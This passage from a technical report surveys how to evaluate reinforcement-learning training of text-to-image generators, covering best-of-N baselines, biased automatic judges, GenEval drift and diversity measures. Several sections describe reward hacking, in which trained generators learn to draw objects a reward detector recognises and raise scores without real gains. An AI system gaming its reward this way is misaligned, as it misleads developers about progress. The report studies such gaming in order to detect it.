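A single image from the trained generator was correct for 68.0% of the prompts, compared with 41.2% for the original generator. With a perfect picker, the original generator needed 7.5 images per prompt to match the trained generator's single image (95% interval 5.9 to 10.0). With InternVL3.5 as the picker, it did not match that rate, reaching 58.8% with 16 images and 60.3% with 32. The sets of 16 contained a correct image for 75.6% of the prompts, so InternVL3.5 often failed to pick a correct image when there was one.

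Generating one image took 1.75 seconds on a graphics card, and best-of-16 took 28.7 seconds. If one image from the trained model can replace best-of-16, training that takes 2,000 GPU hours saves computing time overall after about 267,000 prompts.

### Positions are a separate case

The average exchange rate combines two very different results. In one test, people looked through up to eight original images for each prompt until they found a correct one. They found one for 52% of the 79 prompts that ask for a position, while a single trained image was correct for 92%. On the other 319 prompts, three original images matched one trained image (76.2% against 75.9%).

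This pattern appeared in every comparison that people judged. The table shows the accuracy of the selected original image minus that of one trained image, in percentage points.

| Who selects the original image | All prompts | No position | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 from 16, first check | −5.5 | +2.2 | −36.7 |
| InternVL3.5 from 16, second check | −6.5 | +1.6 | −39.2 |
| Larger InternVL3.5 from 16 | −2.3 | +5.6 | −34.2 |
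| Perfect picker from 8 | −9.3 | +0.3 | −48.1 |
| Perfect picker from 32 | −4.8 | +4.1 | −40.5 |
| A person from 8 | 0.0 | +10.0 | −40.5 |

The perfect picker did worse than a person because it relied on the two automatic judges, which reject some correct images.

Training helped less on prompts with two counts, such as "three books and four bottles". People judged the best-of-16 image correct 36.7% of the time and the trained model's image correct only 18.3% of the time. This may be because GenEval's training prompts each include a count for only one kind of object.

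With up to 128 tries per prompt, the trained generator solved 20 prompts that the original did not, and the original solved 3 that the trained one did not. Given 1,024 tries, the original solved 10 of those 20, so for about half of them, training made a very rare success common. For the other ten, the original had no successes in the test that training could have amplified. Eight of those ten specify a position and unusual colours, such as "a green laptop left of a pink pizza".

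Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, found a similar division on GenEval's own prompts. For single objects, pairs of objects, counts and colours, one image from the trained model matched 4 to 10 from the original, and the share of prompts with at least one correct image in 32 tries hardly changed. For positions, that share rose from 69% to 100%, and even 128 images from the original model did not match one from the trained model. They call the first pattern sharpening and the second unlocking.

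The original generator failed all 32 tries on each of 31 position prompts, but the trained one succeeded on these prompts 93% of the time. In a larger sample for the same prompts, the original drew both objects in 28% of its images but arranged them correctly in only 5% of those, which shows a strong bias toward the wrong layout. Zhang and Liu suggest that successes on other position prompts corrected this bias, since the generator uses the same weights for every prompt.

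They also trained their own version on position prompts alone. After 26,000 images, it improved only about as much as the original generator would with one extra draw, and it still almost always failed on prompts that the original had never solved. After 78,000 images, its success rate on those prompts was 45% if both objects had appeared in training and 14% if neither had. An early rise in reward can therefore come entirely from sharpening. The evidence is limited because they ran each setting only once, used no human labels, and scored the images with the same detector they used for the reward.

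### Why the judges disagree

Bhatnagar's two automatic judges produced different results on his main question, so he had people label the images. For each prompt, they judged one image that InternVL3.5 had selected from 16 and one random image from a trained generator, without knowing which generator had made each image. The table compares their verdicts with those of the automatic judges on the same 796 images. The gaps were calculated from unrounded figures.

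| Judged by | Selected original images correct | Trained images correct | Gap in points | Correct images passed (original / trained) | Wrong images passed (original / trained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% | −5.5 | – | – |
| Detector | 59.5% | 70.4% | −10.8 | 78.9% / 89.7% | 13.6% / 9.4% |
| Vision-language model | 77.1% | 76.6% | +0.5 | 95.0% / 95.0% | 34.7% / 18.8% |

If a is the true share of correct images, and t and f are again the pass rates for correct and wrong images, the judge reports

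$$a\,t+(1-a)\,f$$

If a judge's t (the share of correct images it passes) and f (the share of incorrect images it passes) were the same for both generators, it would usually report a gap that has the right sign but is too small. The detector's t differs between the two groups, which makes its reported gap larger. If it had passed 89.7% of the correct images in both groups, it would have reported a gap of about 3 points instead of 10.8. The vision-language model has the same t for both groups, but its higher f for the selected images hides the gap.

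Most of the detector's uneven treatment came from prompts with colours. Its rules use the same colour classifier as the GenEval reward, so the generator may have learned to draw colours that this classifier recognises. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the unevenness remained when Bhatnagar used a different classifier. Object size doesn't explain the unevenness, because larger objects are easier to detect and the trained generator's objects were smaller.

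The vision-language model failed for a different reason. InternVL3.5 had ranked each selected image above 15 others, so the incorrect ones tended to have faults that such models miss. A verifier tested only on random images may therefore look more reliable than it is on the images that best-of-N selection keeps for training.

The evidence of bias is weaker for the detector than for the vision-language model. In the first check, only the vision-language model's error remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In a second check with newly drawn images, the detector overestimated the gap by 3.8 points, which could be due to chance, while the vision-language model underestimated it by 10.1 points.

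Bhatnagar lists other limits. The main results concern one original generator. A second, FLUX.1-dev, showed a similar gap, but no person labelled its images. All the prompts follow the wording of the training prompts, which may favour the trained generator. Two researchers made nearly all the labels in the human checks, and most images have only one label. The first of these checks was not part of the original plan. In the test where people searched through eight images, one person judged all the original images for a prompt in a row, which may have made that person more lenient. The large gap on position prompts does not depend on that test, because it appears in every row of the table.

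### GenEval has drifted from human judgement

GenEval agreed well with people on images from 2023, but newer generators produce more images that people accept and GenEval rejects. *UniEvo-VL* cites a 2025 result by Amita Kamath and others, in which people judged 96.7% of the images from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image correct, while GenEval scored them at 82.1%. The generator had rewritten the prompts before generating the images.

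*EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for controlling generation, reports an audit of 227 images that GenEval had rejected. GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them (83.7%) correct. An audit by a model is weaker evidence than one by humans, and because this one covered only rejected images, it does not show how many wrong images GenEval accepts.

These results make very high GenEval scores hard to interpret. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scores 0.95 after Flow-GRPO, well above Gemini's 0.82 for images that people almost always accepted. Part of a score near 1 may come from learning to draw objects in a way the detector recognizes. On Bhatnagar's prompts with known objects, the official GenEval program and the reward version passed 81% to 86% of the correct trained images but only 56% to 70% of the correct selected originals. The two programs measured gaps of 10 to 17 points where people found gaps of 6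 to 7.

For the prompt "a purple bear", the original generator always draws a purple toy, which the detector classifies as a teddy bear, so every image fails. Zhang and Liu found that the version trained with a KL penalty still draws the toy. The version trained without one draws an animal and passes every time, so its score improves even though a person might have accepted either picture.

Small differences in the scoring program also affect the score. Unlike GenEval's official rule, the reward in Flow-GRPO never gives full credit to an image with surplus objects. About 13% of the original generator's images pass the official rule but fail the stricter one. When the same images are scored under both rules, training raises the score from 0.64 to 0.94 under the official rule and from 0.51 to 0.91 under the stricter one.

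GenEval 2 has 800 longer prompts, each with three to ten requirements, and uses a vision-language model to check whether images meet them. It leaves more room for scores to improve, but the vision-language model makes different kinds of errors from the detector it replaces.

### When more samples overtake training

In *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, Wang and Ying (2026) compared best-of-N results from the original generator and from trained ones, for N up to 128. The table gives the generators' scores on GenEval 2, where 1 is perfect. The same vision-language model picked the best image and scored it.

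| Images drawn | Original | Flow-GRPO | QUPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.235 | 0.229 |
| 4 | 0.337 | 0.373 | 0.384 |
| 16 | 0.498 | 0.507 | 0.533 |
| 32 | 0.568 | 0.566 | 0.596 |
| 128 | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.700 |

Flow-GRPO's advantage shrinks as N grows and turns into a small disadvantage at 32. To explain this, Wang and Ying sort the images for each prompt by score and compare the two generators at each rank. Let ΔQ(u) be the average difference in score, trained minus original, at rank u, where 0 is the worst image and 1 is the best. The advantage with N images is

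$$A_N=\int_0^1 \Delta Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

The average score (N = 1) weights all ranks equally, but the best-of-128 score puts half of its weight on the top 0.54% of images. Training can therefore raise the average and still lower the best-of-128 score if it removes rare, excellent images.

Suppose an original generator succeeds 20% of the time on each of two prompts. After training, it always succeeds on the first and never on the second. The average success rate per image rises from 20% to 50%. But the original generator has a 59% chance of at least one success in 4 images per prompt, and a 97% chance in 16. The trained generator stays at 50% however many images it draws.

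The reversal did not occur on every task. The trained generators' lead shrank for lettering but did not disappear, and it hardly changed for human preference. Bhatnagar did not find a reversal either. With a perfect picker for both generators, the trained one still led by 11.8 points at N = 32. His prompts were shorter, and an image had to pass two different judges. In Wang and Ying's test, the same model selects and scores the images, so an image that fools it is more likely to be selected and also gets a high score. The results at N = 128 may therefore partly measure how often each generator produces such images.

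The proposed remedy, QUPO, changes only how much credit each image receives during reinforcement learning. Credit depends on how much an image raises the expected best score in sets of several sizes, so a rare success counts for more. The generator trained with QUPO scored lower on GenEval than the one trained with Flow-GRPO (0.88 against 0.95), but it stayed ahead of the original generator on GenEval 2 up to N = 128.

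### Separating the method from the retries

Many systems now combine an image generator with programs that plan, rewrite prompts and check the images. Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *Is It the Agent or the Retry?*, tested how much of these systems' reported gain comes from simply trying again. Their baseline uses a system's strongest generator to make images from the unchanged prompt, and returns the first one that a verifier accepts. If none passes within the allowed number of tries, it returns the highest-scoring image.

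On GenEval, this baseline scored 0.962 with at most four tries, compared with 0.96 for OctoT2I, a system that chooses among five generators. It scored 0.818 with at most five tries, compared with 0.696 for GenPilot, a system that searches for better prompts. With unlimited tries, the chance that the accepted image is correct equals the fraction of correct images in a filtered training set, so the verifier's two error rates limit retrying just as they limit filtering.

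On GenEval 2, retrying explained much less of the improvement. Even the best of five images, chosen with the benchmark's own score, reached only 48.7 out of 100, while the GEMS system's reported score is 63.5. GEMS must have gained something from its planning and rewritten prompts, unless differences between the two papers' settings account for the gap.

Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned a generator on images that a verifier had selected, and it learned no more than from random ones. They explain this by the amount of information in the selected data. If a share α of the images for a prompt passes and the developer draws K images, the expected information is

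$$I_K(\alpha)=\big(1-(1-\alpha)^K\big)\,(-\log\alpha)$$

The first factor is the chance that at least one of the K images generated for a prompt passes. The second is the KL divergence between the passing images and all images. With K = 4, a prompt with a 90% pass rate contributes 0.11, one with a 20% pass rate contributes 0.95, and one with a 2% pass rate contributes 0.30. With K = 100, the prompt with a 2% pass rate contributes 3.39, the most of the three. The failure may therefore be specific to data with few tries per prompt.

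Selection did not help on BAGEL either, but it did help in DreamSync. A developer cannot assume that selection will or won't help, so each loop needs a best-of-N baseline from the original generator and a control trained on unselected images.

### What to measure after each round

The program that measures progress should differ from the one that supplied the training feedback. In Iterative Prompt Relabeling, the same detector did both. If a loop trains on a detector's feedback, a vision-language model can provide a separate check, but it should not be one that selected the images being compared.

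People should check images from the first and last rounds without knowing which round each came from. If the developer plans to use best-of-N after training, people should check both the selected images and random ones. Bhatnagar's first check used 796 images, which would cost about $480 at the 60 cents per annotation that Ghosh and colleagues paid. That check measured the gap to within about 5 points either way, so human checks of this size cannot confirm a gain of one or two points between neighbouring rounds. Halving the uncertainty would take about four times as many prompts.

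Automatic scores also vary by chance. Hindsight Twins (Li et al.) estimates a standard error of 1.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 2.4 for FLUX.2-klein on 400 GenEval 2 prompts with one image each. Averaging four images per prompt reduces these to 0.6 and 1.2. The paper also uses a vision-language model to check for unrequested styles with four yes-or-no questions, covering changes such as the sunsets that one critic had introduced. A benchmark that checks only objects and positions would not detect this drift.

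The test prompts should include objects and combinations that the loop never used, to show whether the gain extends beyond the training prompts. A few prompts on unrelated subjects are also useful, because self-training can make images of those subjects worse.

Variety has to be measured separately for each prompt. A generator that draws one dog for every dog prompt and one car for every car prompt still produces a varied collection overall. The simplest measure is the average distance between pairs of images for the same prompt. With z_i as the unit-length list of features that an image model extracts from image i, it is

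$$d=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\big(1-z_i^{\top}z_j\big)$$

The Vendi score estimates how many clearly different images a set contains. It starts from the n × n table of similarities between the images, divides it by n, and computes its eigenvalues λ_i, which add up to one:

$$\text{Vendi}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

The Vendi score is 1 if all n images are identical and n if they have nothing in common. It can reveal a collapse to two pictures that the average distance alone doesn't reveal. Suppose 32 images consist of 16 copies of one picture and 16 of a completely different one. Their average distance is 0.52 and their Vendi score is 2. If all 32 images instead differ from one another by 0.52, the average distance is the same but the Vendi score is about 11.

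On Bhatnagar's prompts, training lowered the Vendi score for 32 images from 4.28 to 3.08 and the average distance from 0.29 to 0.21. Some of this loss is harmless, because wrong images add variety too. In a fairer comparison, using only eight correct images for the same prompt, the score fell from 2.61 to 2.19. Zhang and Liu found the largest loss on position prompts, where the trained generator tends to repeat a single layout. The public version they tested was trained with a KL penalty, which did not prevent this narrowing.

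Image quality also needs a score that was not part of the reward. In *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) distinguish semantic collapse, where the content becomes unrecognisable, from diversity collapse, where the images become too similar. They test for semantic collapse with learned reward models such as ImageReward, and for diversity collapse with pairwise distances. *EvalGIM* (2024), an evaluation library, plots realism, variety and fit to the prompt together, so users can see when a gain in one comes with a loss in another.

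The table shows the typical pattern of readings, relative to the original generator, for each outcome. The patterns can overlap, and a loop may show several at once.

| Measurement | Real gain | Reward hacking | Narrowing | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts used in training | Rise | Rise | Rise or stay level | May rise at first, then fall |
| People and an unrelated judge | Rise | Stay level or fall | Rise or stay level | Fall |
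| Accuracy on unseen prompts | Rises | Stays level or falls | Varies | Falls, even on unrelated subjects |
| Variety among correct images | Holds | Varies | Falls | Usually falls |
| Image quality | Holds | Often falls | Holds | Falls |
| Best-of-N from both generators, judged by people | Trained one leads, even at large N | Little or no lead at any N | Lead shrinks or reverses as N grows | Trained one falls behind |

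The Flow-GRPO version trained with a KL penalty fits the pattern of a real improvement with some loss of variety. People judged more of its images correct, its accuracy on the new objects rose from 67.1% to 92.8%, and its average aesthetic score stayed at about 5.4, but its correct images became less varied. The version trained without the penalty scored about as well with GenEval's detector, but Zhang and Liu found that its images shared a pale background and nearly identical compositions. On Bhatnagar's prompts, it did no better than best-of-16 sampling from the original generator.
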